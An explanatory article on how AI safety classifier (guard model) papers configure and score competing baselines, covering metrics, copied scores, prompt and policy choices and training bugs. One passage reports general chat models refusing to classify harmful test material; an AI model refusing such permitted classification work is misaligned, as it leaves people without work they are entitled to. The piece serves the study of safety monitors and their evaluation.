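# How AI safety tool papers configure the competitors they compare against

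## What a baseline comparison is and how guard models are scored

A baseline comparison is the part of a technical paper that compares a new method's scores with those of existing methods, called baselines. Papers that introduce AI safety tools usually contain one, and it usually supports their main claim, that the new tool beats the older ones. The authors normally run the comparison themselves, choosing the test data and each older tool's version, instructions and sensitivity. The older tools are then author-configured baselines, meaning that people with a competing method chose their settings. The authors disclose most of these choices, and some of the choices help the older tools, but any of them can change the result.

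Guard models are a convenient case because many teams publish them and test them on the same few data sets. A guard model (also called a guardrail or safety classifier) reads what a user writes to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and labels it safe or unsafe. The rows below come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team introduced a family of guard models. Each cell is an F1 score on one set of test prompts. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

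| Model | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | HarmBench | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.5 | 76.4 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 99.5 | 53.8 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 89.4 | 80.7 | 98.9 | 72.1 | 99.5 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.3 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 54.2 | 70.4 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 81.4 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 98.5 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
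| PolyGuard (7B) | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 | 74.1 | 100.0 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 91.4 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 90.0* |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 76.0 | 82.5 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 97.4 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 90.0* |

The last two rows show the same model in two modes. The starred average uses the higher of the two modes' scores on each test set, and it is higher than either mode's own average.

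In the last column, Qwen3Guard beats PolyGuard by three points. *PGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba group, reports the opposite order, with PolyGuard averaging 82.9 and the same version of Qwen3Guard 81.4 on six sets of prompts that overlap with the seven above. *GLiGuard* (2026) also ranks PolyGuard first on prompts, at 89.4. These results may all be correct, since the test sets differ and *PGuard* kept Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout. But a row in such a table is hard to interpret without knowing what task and instructions the researchers gave the model, what setting they ran it at, what the number measures, and what kind of fairness they were aiming for.

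### What a guard model does

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the design that many later models follow. The guard is an ordinary language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, trained further on part of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Each input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction about whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it then lists the categories violated. Its score is the probability it gives to the first word of the answer.

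The instruction about whose messages to judge separates two tasks. In prompt classification, the guard judges whether the user is requesting or expressing something harmful. In response classification, it judges whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, with the prompt as context. A prompt and its response can have different labels. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is harmless but the response is harmful. If a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless. A guard can be good at one task and mediocre at the other, so papers report separate tables. PolyGuard, the strongest of the older models on prompts in the table above, drops to 74.0 on responses in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, below WildGuard at 79.9.

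The policy text is the list of forbidden categories and their definitions. No standard list of harms exists, so each model comes with its own policy, and its developer decides which categories to include and what counts as a violation of each. Llama Guard's original policy has six categories, including guns and illegal weapons. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also has six, but they include profanity. Qwen3Guard has nine, including copyright violation. Some guards receive the policy text with every input, so a user can replace it with another. WildGuard's standard input has no list of categories, so its policy exists only in the labels it was trained on. Test sets also have their own policies, and Inan and colleagues pointed out that two policies with the same categories may still differ on what counts as a violation.

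### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a guard reads 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 160 out of 240, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

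F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / (0.667 + 0.80) = 0.727

Papers print this F1 score as 0.727 or 72.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard cannot get a high F1 with recall alone. The calculation does not include the 720 harmless prompts that the guard correctly let through. The score also depends on which class counts as positive. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) state in *GuardReasoner* that harmful examples are the positives, which is the usual convention. If harmless prompts were the positives, the same guard would score 92.3.

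Most guards produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as "unsafe". Raising the threshold makes the guard flag less, which reduces false alarms but increases missed harms. The resulting numbers of missed harms and false alarms (here 40 and 80) are the guard's operating point. Some developers offer named modes instead of a numeric threshold. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. *RealGuard* (2026) lists each mode in its own row. An F1 score describes only one operating point, so it can change when the threshold does.

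AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds at once. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step from the top, notes precision and recall at each step, plots one against the other and measures the area underneath. A common way to do the sum is

AUPRC ≈ Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall at step k. A guard that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one gets 1. A guard that ranks at random gets roughly the share of harmful prompts in the test set, 0.2 in the example. AUPRC therefore measures how well a guard orders examples, whether or not anyone has found a good threshold for it. It needs graded scores, and Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or for Microsoft's Azure moderation service, which gave them no probabilities.

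The two measures can rank guards differently. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, Qwen3Guard has the best overall AUPRC, at 94.06 against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard. But LLaDA-Guard has the best F1, at 84.91, while Qwen3Guard scores 82.75 and also ranks below WildGuard and NemoGuard. A company that installs a guard has to run it at a particular threshold, so F1 is closer to the performance it will get if it uses the same threshold. AUPRC is closer to what the model could do after someone has tuned it.

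### The recurring models and test sets

Eight guard models, or families of them, turn up repeatedly in these comparisons:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, has gone through four versions. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the first grew out of Llama 2 and the third out of Llama 3.1, so the name without a version number does not identify a baseline.
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges prompts and responses and also detects whether a response is a refusal.
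- ShieldGemma, from Google, comes in three sizes and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates one stated rule.
- NemoGuard, from Nvidia, builds on the data set that Ghosh and Varshney (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, presented: 34,248 labelled exchanges between people and language models.
- PolyGuard covers 17 languages. Its training data, according to *PolyGuard* (2025), comes partly from machine translation of WildGuard's data.
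- Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, comes in three sizes and covers 119 languages and dialects.
- GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
- DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, checks conversations against whatever rules the user writes.

The test sets recur too, partly because later teams adopted the selection in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). The counts below follow those in *WildGuard*.

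| Test set | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real user prompts from a public chatbot demo | 2,853 prompts, 362 harmful |
| OpenAI Moderation | Texts with labels in eight risk categories | 1,680 texts, 522 harmful |
| Aegis | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with new human labels; Aegis 2.0 is its successor | 359 prompts, 233 harmful |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic prompts, nearly half of them adversarial (disguised to slip past safeguards), with responses | 1,756 prompts, 810 harmful |
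| HarmBench | Requests written to elicit harmful behaviour; a second set contains responses | 239 prompts, all harmful; 602 responses |
| XSTest | Prompts that test for excessive caution; guard papers often use responses to them | 446 responses |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Handwritten prompts on severe harms such as child abuse and suicide | 100 prompts, all harmful |

The last column affects how to read an F1 score. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no harmless prompts, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always perfect. A guard that flagged every input would score 100 on both, but only 22.5 on ToxicChat. F1 on these two benchmarks can also be well above the share of prompts a guard catches. ShieldGemma's 60.6 on HarmBench in the opening table means that it caught about 104 of the 239 prompts, or 44%.

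### Three meanings of a fair comparison

People who call a comparison fair may be using any of three standards, and a table can meet one and fail the other two.

Under the first standard, each tool runs as shipped, with the prompt and settings its makers recommend. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It ran Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and NemoGuard with the prompts from their model cards (the documentation published with a model), and used custom definitions of harm where a model allowed them. Its new test set, DynaBench, contains 543 conversations governed by rules mostly unrelated to ordinary safety, such as a ban on offering discounts. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1 on it, WildGuard 20.9 and the largest DynaGuard model 73.1. These scores are useful to a buyer with similar rules because they show roughly how each tool performs when first installed, but they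 are weak evidence about which method is better, because the older guards had never trained on such rules.

Judging methods requires a serious effort to find the settings at which each tool performs best. GPT-4 has no official guard prompt, so Rao and colleagues tried several and kept the one that performed best. The Azure service returns a severity level instead of a probability, so Inan and colleagues tried six cut-offs and used the one with the highest average precision on the data set being tested. Both choices favoured a competitor. This standard is demanding and somewhat imprecise, because "best" depends on how long somebody searched. A search that uses the test data itself also makes any tool look better than it will be in practice.

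Neither standard isolates the cause of a gain. To do that, a comparison must give each tool the same training data, underlying language model and tuning budget (the number of configurations tried, or the computing and labour spent, to improve one method), and vary only the idea under study. Inan and colleagues ran a small comparison like this when they trained both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat in the same setup. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match plain Llama 2 trained on all of it, which is decent evidence that the gain came from Llama Guard's earlier safety training.

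In the WildGuard paper, Rao and colleagues reported an average F1 of 86.1 for WildGuard and 74.4 for the first Llama Guard on five public sets of prompts. A buyer choosing between the two in 2024 could take the gap of nearly twelve points more or less at face value, but the scores alone don't show what caused it. WildGuard builds on a newer language model, Mistral, which might explain the gap. To check this, the team also trained Llama 2, the model underneath the first Llama Guard, on WildGuard's data, and it averaged 86.0. The newer base model therefore explains almost none of the gap, which must come from the training data and the way the team used it.

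Hoover and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with the same recipe, one on ordinary safety data and the other on DynaBench's training data. The first scored 33.3 on DynaBench and the second 75.4. Most of DynaGuard's lead over the older guards on this benchmark therefore probably comes from training on free-form rules. The rival guards in the comparison did not have this training, which might close much of the gap.

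Many tables compare some tools at their default settings with others that have been tuned. *PGuard* runs most rivals with their official weights and default settings, but calibrates its own model's thresholds on a held-out validation set. It also calibrates two rivals that lacked official settings. Each of these choices is reasonable, and the paper discloses them all.

### What the authors decide for a competitor

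For every competitor in such a table, the authors of the new tool settle most or all of the following:

- which version and size of the competitor to use;
- whether to copy its score from an earlier paper, run the released model again or rebuild the method from its description;
- which prompt and policy text it receives;
- which threshold or mode it runs at;
- how much tuning it gets, and whether it may train on data like the test data;
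- whether it appears in the table at all;
- which test sets and labels to use, and how to average the results;
- how many times to repeat each run;
- which judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models, decides what counts as a success, where the test needs one.

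## Copied, re-run and reimplemented scores

Copying a competitor's score from an earlier paper takes little effort, but the score depends on the settings the earlier team chose. Re-running the released model lets authors test all the tools in the same pipeline, which helps only if they run each tool correctly. Reimplementing the method from its description leaves the most room for mistakes, and is usually a last resort for a competitor published as a training recipe without a released model. One results table may contain all three kinds of score, and authors do not always label them.

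### Copied scores

In 2024 Rao and colleagues measured WildGuard's F1 at 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation and 70.8 on ToxicChat. The same two numbers appear in *ShieldGemma* later that year, in the GuardReasoner paper by Liu and colleagues, and in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), which introduces an open-source guard model and the software to deploy it, also reports them.

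Agreement to the decimal does not prove copying, because WildGuard's weights are public and a careful re-run on the same prompts could give the same result. There is better evidence of copying in GuardReasoner. Liu and colleagues write that they used the baselines' original code to replicate their results, and they report scores to two decimals. But in their prompt table, all 36 scores for six older tools (OpenAI's moderation service, the first two Llama Guards, two versions of Nvidia's first Aegis guard, and WildGuard) have a zero in the second decimal place and match the one-decimal figures that Rao and colleagues published. The second decimal varies for models that Rao and colleagues had not tested, such as ShieldGemma.

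Copying scores does not disadvantage WildGuard, because its own developers, Rao and colleagues, reported the 72.1. They also produced Llama Guard's scores of 75.8 and 61.6 on the same two test sets, so each later team that copied those scores reused a baseline configured by a rival's developers. Any mistake in the original set-up would now be in several papers and would look as if several teams had confirmed it.

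Copied numbers can carry a paper's main claim. Google's team announced that ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard by 10.8 points of AUPRC on public benchmarks and WildGuard by 4.3 points of F1. Both figures are differences between averages over OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. For WildGuard the sum is

(82.1 + 69.4) / 2 − (72.1 + 70.8) / 2 = 75.75 − 71.45 = 4.3

Google's team measured ShieldGemma-9B's two scores and compared them with scores it copied for WildGuard, Llama Guard and GPT-4. The team discloses this in the caption of its results table, where it attributes the competitors' scores on these test sets to Inan and colleagues and to a 2024 Nvidia paper on the first Aegis guards. That attribution cannot be complete, because WildGuard is newer than both papers. All ten of the competitors' F1 scores match those reported by Rao and colleagues, so the caption probably covers only the AUPRC scores.

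The origin of the scores matters because the two teams worked differently. ShieldGemma's F1 is the score at its best threshold, whereas WildGuard gives only a yes-or-no verdict. The GPT-4 row also seems to cover two versions of the model. Google's team used the June 2023 version on its own test data, with its own prompts, while Rao and colleagues used a January 2024 version and the best of several prompts.

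All 78 scores for rival models in Wang and Li's table of English prompts (13 rows and six test sets) are identical to the Qwen Team's. Wang and Li write only that they evaluated their guard "following the methodology of Qwen3Guard", which a reader could take to mean that they ran the rivals again. One of the scores is doubtful because the Qwen Team published two values for it. Wang and Li give the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 85.6 on WildGuardTest, as the Qwen Team's main results do, but a later Qwen Team table gives 88.4. The model's 13 other prompt scores in that table match the main results.

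In Wang and Li's table of results on Chinese prompts, the XSTest column contains, in all 13 rival rows, the scores that the Qwen Team reported for Chinese responses rather than prompts. With that column included, PolyGuard averages 70.4 and ranks below every version of Qwen3Guard. On the other two columns, it averages 78.5 and ranks above all three sizes of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Wang and Li's own guard comes first either way, but its lead over PolyGuard shrinks from 17.0 points to 6.3 when the XSTest column is excluded.

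Copying scores also makes a surprising result for the new tool hard to interpret. On SafeRLHF, a set of labelled responses, Wang and Li's guard scores 95.4 and the best rival 70.5. On BeaverTails, a similar set, it scores slightly below several versions of Qwen3Guard. The large lead on SafeRLHF may come from a better model, from related training data, or from a difference between Wang and Li's test data and the data used for the copied scores. Wang and Li could test the last possibility with little extra work by running one rival through their own pipeline and checking whether its score matched the copied one.

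Copying errors can favour competitors. Liu and colleagues also compared guards on refusal detection, the task of recognising that a chatbot has declined a request. For six tools, their XSTest scores match the neighbouring column for harmful-response detection in Rao and colleagues' table. Llama Guard 2 is therefore listed at 90.8 instead of 64.1, and WildGuard at 94.7 instead of 92.8. Only OpenAI's moderation service is listed too low, at 46.6 instead of 58.6. Correcting WildGuard's score would lower its refusal average from 89.94 to about 89.5, and the lead of their largest GuardReasoner model over WildGuard would grow from 0.02 points to about 0.4.

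### Re-run models

Teams that re-run a competitor's model often get scores close to those others report. Hoover and colleagues ran WildGuard on five sets of responses for the DynaGuard paper and came within 1.5 points of its developers' score on every one. Their results for the largest GuardReasoner model were within a point of Liu and colleagues' on the same five sets. Three teams ran Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest responses and got 69.5, 69.9 and 70.8.

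ShieldGemma is an exception. The table below collects its F1 scores from four papers. A dash means that the authors gave no score.

| Reported by | Model size | OpenAI Moderation, prompts | ToxicChat, prompts | HarmBench, responses | XSTest, responses | WildGuardTest, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShieldGemma* | 2B | 81.2 | 70.4 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 2B | 13.9 | 6.9 | 35.4 | 65.6 | 20.1 |
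| *ShieldGemma* | 9B | 82.1 | 69.4 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 9B | 78.6 | 67.9 | 56.4 | 73.9 | 47.0 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 9B | 82.1 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 86.3 | 49.9 |
| *ShieldGemma* | 27B | 80.5 | 72.9 | – | – | – |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 27B | 80.5 | 72.9 | 62.9 | 83.0 | 52.4 |
| Hoover and colleagues | not stated | – | – | 44.1 | 60.2 | 41.6 |

The smallest model shows the largest gap, 81.2 against 13.9 on the same test set. Two of its other scores in GuardReasoner's table help to explain what happened. They come from test sets with only harmful prompts, where recall follows from F1 alone:

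recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

ShieldGemma-2B's score of 5.83 on SimpleSafetyTests therefore means that in this run it flagged 3 of 100 prompts about severe harms and passed the rest as safe. The 9B model flagged 85 of the same 100. On HarmBench, the 2B model's score of 11.81 means that it flagged 15 of 239 prompts.

ShieldGemma is easy to run wrongly. Google's *Model Page* for it warns that the full prompt must follow a specific pattern for optimal performance. The pattern contains one rule at a time, and the score for that rule is

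p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the model gives to those two words at the start of its answer. To get one score per text, Google's team calculated p for every type of harm and kept the highest value. Reporting F1 at the best threshold then raised the result further. For OpenAI Moderation the team made two more adjustments. It used the test set's own definitions of harm, and it entered each text as a chatbot's response to an empty prompt, because the texts come from web pages and resemble neither prompts nor responses.

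A team that asks about all the rules at once, or that reads the printed answer instead of the two probabilities, is in effect running a different classifier. In their published ShieldGemma prompt, Hoover and colleagues leave room for a whole policy and ask whether the agent violates "the above policies". This departs from Google's procedure and may explain part of their low scores, which also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 11 points on the three sets of responses. They do not state which size of ShieldGemma they ran, and it cannot be inferred from their scores. Two of the three scores lie between Liu and colleagues' results for the 2B and 9B models, and the XSTest score is lower than both.

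The cause of ShieldGemma-2B's collapse in GuardReasoner is unknown. A wrong template or a missing policy would probably have hurt the 9B model too, yet the 9B scores come within four points of Google's. The smaller model may be more sensitive to such changes, or its probability of "Yes" may rarely exceed a default cut-off of 0.5, even when it ranks texts well. A fault in loading the model could also produce such low scores. But a gap of more than 60 points from the developers' figure suggests a fault in the set-up, so the row is very weak evidence about how good ShieldGemma-2B is.

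The 9B rows have a smaller problem. The Qwen Team's scores on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat equal Google's, as they do for the 27B model. On the four other prompt sets where both the Qwen Team and Liu and colleagues tested ShieldGemma-9B and Google's report has no score, the Qwen Team's results are 3.5 to 8.2 points lower than Liu and colleagues'. The Qwen Team most likely copied two scores per row and measured the others. If so, the average of 70.4 that its report gives ShieldGemma on English prompts combines best-threshold scores with scores from an ordinary run. Neither team's paper explains why the 9B model gets 86.3 on XSTest responses in one and 73.9 in the other.

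Authors who compare against a commercial service have no weights to load, but they still have to decide which part of its output to use. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) found that the flag missed too many harmful prompts and instead used the highest of 18 category scores, which allowed the service to be tested at any threshold. *Optimus* (2025), a paper about keeping chatbots from turning toxic during further training, used the flag on the grounds that the service provides no probability scores. The service averaged an F1 of 74.5 in those tests, against 90.3 for the paper's own best models. Using only the flag can understate how well the service detects harm. In Google's ShieldGemma table, the service has an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat, which Rao and colleagues had obtained from its yes-or-no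 labels, but an AUPRC of 58.8.

Authors also have to decide what to do when a model gives no usable answer. Liu and colleagues tried several general chat models as guards and found that they often refused to classify harmful material. GPT-4o rejected 37% of the requests on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%. The team counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful" (or "refusal", on the refusal task), which it considered fair. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, this rule can only raise a score, and Claude scored 100. About seven in eight ToxicChat prompts are harmless, so a rejection there is likely to be a false alarm, and Claude scored 43.7, well below the first Llama Guard's 61.6. A buyer may want to count rejections this way, since a guard that refuses to answer is a nuisance, but the resulting score is a much less useful measure of whether the model can tell harmful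 prompts from harmless ones.

Missing answers also affected Hoover and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the scores that NemoGuard's developers had published. They reproduced every score except the F1 on WildGuardTest responses, which they measured as 64.5 and the developers had reported as 77.5. NemoGuard answers in JSON, a text format with named fields. When they looked through the outputs, they found that some had a verdict on the user's message but none on the chatbot's response.

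They give no count of these answers, but a fairly modest number could account for the whole gap. Suppose precision and recall both start at 77.5%, and the evaluation program counts a missing verdict as "safe". If this removes 29% of the guard's correct flags and 29% of its mistaken ones, precision stays the same, recall falls to 55%, and F1 falls to 64.5. The prompt may be partly at fault. The NemoGuard prompt that Hoover and colleagues published includes an instruction to rate both messages, but its output format has a field for the response rating only. Chance may also have contributed, since the score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over three runs.

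The 77.5 also appears in the Qwen Team's table and in Liu and colleagues' GuardReasoner table, which lists NemoGuard as Aegis Guard 2.0. Both scores are probably copies, because Liu and colleagues report only four scores for the model across their prompt and response tables, leaving the other cells blank, and the Qwen Team's table includes the same four. Hoover and colleagues' 64.5 is therefore the only one of these figures that clearly comes from an independent run. The Qwen Team also reports a score of 81.4 for NemoGuard on HarmBench responses, which is not one of those four, while Hoover and colleagues report 69.4.

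### Rebuilt baselines and faulty software

Sometimes no existing tool does the task, so researchers have to adapt one built for something else. Most older guards do not detect refusals, so Rao and colleagues inferred refusals from the guards' harm labels. They counted a response labelled harmful as compliance and one labelled safe as a refusal.

The conversion goes wrong whenever a chatbot gives a helpful answer to a harmless question, because the guard correctly labels the answer safe and the rule records that label as a refusal. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 2 scored 53.8 under the rule and WildGuard scored 88.6. Rao and colleagues recognised the problem and also reported results for harmful prompts alone, where a safe response usually is a refusal. On those prompts, Llama Guard 2 scored 82.2 and WildGuard scored 94.0, so the gap shrank by about two thirds.

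A rebuilt baseline also depends on software that its builders did not write. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs in shared training software had made the baselines in a series of papers too weak. These papers are about mathematics, not safety, but the same problem could affect any baseline that authors train themselves.

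Training a model to reason usually takes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine SFT and RL, and reported that these beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. To make the comparison, they or an earlier team had to train the SFT baseline.

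The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples is too large for the graphics processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, calculates how the model's parameters should change for each one (the gradient), adds up the gradients and then updates the model. To save more memory, users can keep the optimizer, which does the updating, on the computer's main processor, and DeepSpeed then has to copy the gradients there. A change in September 2024 made it copy only the first micro-batch's gradients. With eight micro-batches, for example, each update would use an eighth of the data. Training still ran and produced a plausible model.

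The other bug concerned averaging. The training loss, which measures the model's error, should be an average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model is learning to produce. OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, averaged within each mini-batch first and then averaged the results:

correct loss = (total loss over all tokens) / (total number of tokens)

faulty loss = average of the mini-batches' own averages

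If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct loss is 1.1. The faulty method gives 1.5 because it weights the two mini-batches equally. Solutions vary in length, so this error distorted nearly every training step.

Limozin and colleagues retrained the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and fixed the bugs separately and together. They ran each version three times and averaged its scores over six benchmarks.

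| SFT baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Trained in separate software (verl) | 53.8 |

The last row is a useful check because verl is a separate framework that does not use DeepSpeed. The mixed-policy teams had built their new methods in verl but trained the SFT baselines elsewhere, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines and made the comparisons lopsided. One team, which introduced the Prefix-RFT method, copied its SFT baselines from an earlier paper, so they had the same fault.

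With a sound first stage, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with a published average of 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed-policy methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the recipe scored 43.7 and the best competitor scored 21.5. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

These results are strong evidence that the published comparisons were unsound, but Limozin and colleagues also configured some of the baselines in their corrected table. They rebuilt two of the five mixed-policy methods and copied the scores of the other three. Their rebuilt LUFFY averaged 46.3 in a single run with the mathematics model, while its developers had reported 50.1. They print both numbers, and the standard recipe beats both. On Llama, the best competitor's score of 21.5 was copied from a paper that used a simpler prompt template. For two of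 the methods, Limozin and colleagues could not confirm how the original teams had trained their SFT baselines, so they assumed the teams had used the same faulty software. They also did not test whether mixed-policy training would help after a properly trained SFT stage.

Liu and colleagues trained the guard model GuardReasoner in Llama-Factory, one of the frameworks in which Limozin and colleagues found the averaging bug. Liu and colleagues used a DeepSpeed mode that the optimizer bug does not affect, but the averaging bug may have influenced their training. If so, it would have affected both GuardReasoner and their plain baseline, because they trained both on the same seed data in the same framework. Such a bug can make all the scores somewhat too low while distorting the comparison between them much less.

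## The prompt and policy text a competitor is given

A guard model that runs correctly can still score badly if its input does not suit it. In a comparison, the new tool's developers write most of that input for every competitor. A competitor's own developers usually publish a recommended template, but it rarely covers everything because they wrote it for their own policy and kind of conversation.

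### How a guard's input comes together

The input that Inan and colleagues designed for Llama Guard has four parts, and someone else can make different decisions about each:

1. The task instruction states whose messages to judge. Changing "User" to "Agent" here switches the guard from prompts to responses.
2. The policy text lists numbered categories. A category may have only a name, or also a description of what the chatbot should not do and what it can do, or a few labelled examples as well.
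3. The conversation follows, with each speaker labelled. The person running the guard decides how many turns to include, what to cut if the text is too long, and how to fit in material that is not a conversation, such as the web texts in OpenAI's test set.
4. The output format fixes the form of the answer. The person running the guard also needs a program that converts the answer into a label, and a rule for answers the program cannot read.

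Anyone can change all four when a model's weights are public, but customers of a hosted service such as OpenAI's moderation service control only the text they send. OpenAI fixes the categories and the form of the answer.

The policy text can reverse Llama Guard's verdict, because the model is trained to ignore any category missing from its input. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the categories that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers to keep the model from memorising them. A guard trained this way should label a request for bomb-making instructions safe if its list covers only sexual content. If a team gives it an incomplete or ill-fitting list, it can score badly even when it works as its developers intended.

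### Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set

The labels in the OpenAI Moderation test set follow OpenAI's policy, which differs from Llama Guard's original policy. For example, only OpenAI's has a category for harassment. Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on this test set with three different inputs and compared the results with those of OpenAI's service.

| Tool and input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |
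| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |

Which tool scores higher depends on how much Llama Guard is adapted. OpenAI's service leads by 0.019 when both tools run as shipped, and by 0.009 when Llama Guard receives OpenAI's categories. When the input also contains examples, Llama Guard leads by 0.016. These are small differences on 1,680 texts, and the paper gives no error bars.

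The last row helps only Llama Guard, because OpenAI's service accepts neither a new policy nor examples. But the service needed less adaptation, since OpenAI had trained it on data similar to the test set and the labels are based on its categories. A buyer with an unusual policy would also benefit from adapting a guard, so it would be odd to forbid it in the comparison. The row is good evidence that Llama Guard can learn a new policy from its input, but much weaker evidence that it detects harm better in general.

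Inan and colleagues used the middle setting in their main results table, where Llama Guard trails OpenAI's service, and described the two as close. Reporting only the 0.872 score would also have been accurate, but it would have put Llama Guard ahead.

The Llama Guard paper also tests rival services on its own test set, whose labels follow Llama Guard's policy. For each example, it uses the highest score that a service gave in any of the service's own categories, whether or not that category matched the label. On prompts, OpenAI's service got an AUPRC of 0.764 and Llama Guard got 0.945. The gap reflects differences in both classification ability and policy, and the experiment cannot separate them.

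The team also reported scores for each category, in a way that favoured the rivals. When it scored Llama Guard on guns and illegal weapons, for example, it counted every text outside that category as a negative, including violent threats and requests for illegal drugs. Such texts are hard negatives, which resemble the positives and easily cause false alarms. For OpenAI's service and Google's Perspective API, the team dropped harmful texts from other categories and kept only harmless ones as negatives. It did this because the services' fixed categories have no clear counterparts in Llama Guard's policy, and it warned that the services' scores could be optimistic as a result.

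The help made little difference where the policies did not overlap. OpenAI's service scored 0.035 on gun-related prompts. The full data set has 166 such prompts and 7,228 harmless ones, so a random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the service has no category for guns, its score shows little about how well it detects what OpenAI designed it to detect.

Plain Llama 2 received the harshest treatment. When Inan and colleagues asked it to classify ToxicChat prompts without further training, it produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so they set its AUPRC to zero. Llama Guard scored 0.626. Zero reasonably describes what a user would get from plain Llama 2 with this prompt, but it understates the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, since even a random ranking scores above zero. The team could have compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to "safe"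 and "unsafe" as its first word, whatever it wrote next, much as ShieldGemma's scoring does with "Yes" and "No". However, Inan and colleagues reported the zero only for completeness and based their argument on the comparison in which they trained both models on ToxicChat.

### Running a rival with the new tool's prompt

A general chat model has no official guard template, so authors can search for a good prompt, as Rao and colleagues did for GPT-4, or reuse the prompt from their own tool. Google's team ran GPT-4 with ShieldGemma's prompts. Hoover and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) as their own model, DynaGuard, and asked both to reason before answering.

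Using one prompt for all models can favor the new tool, which has trained on that prompt or a similar one, while its competitors first see it in the test. A shared prompt does give every model the same information, and it rules out different wording as the reason for a difference in scores. On DynaBench, the largest DynaGuard model scored 73.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1. A prompt written for GPT-4o-mini might close that three-point gap. Qwen3-8B scored 60.7, and a prompt written for it probably wouldn't raise its score enough to match DynaGuard's.

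Older guards are harder to configure because they have official templates but were trained on fixed policies. A typical DynaBench policy has ten rules, and the longest has 91. For Llama Guard 3, Hoover and colleagues kept the standard template and its 14 hazard categories and added a fifteenth called "Policy Violations". They put the whole policy under this heading, along with instructions that the chatbot should not break any rule or follow one only in part.

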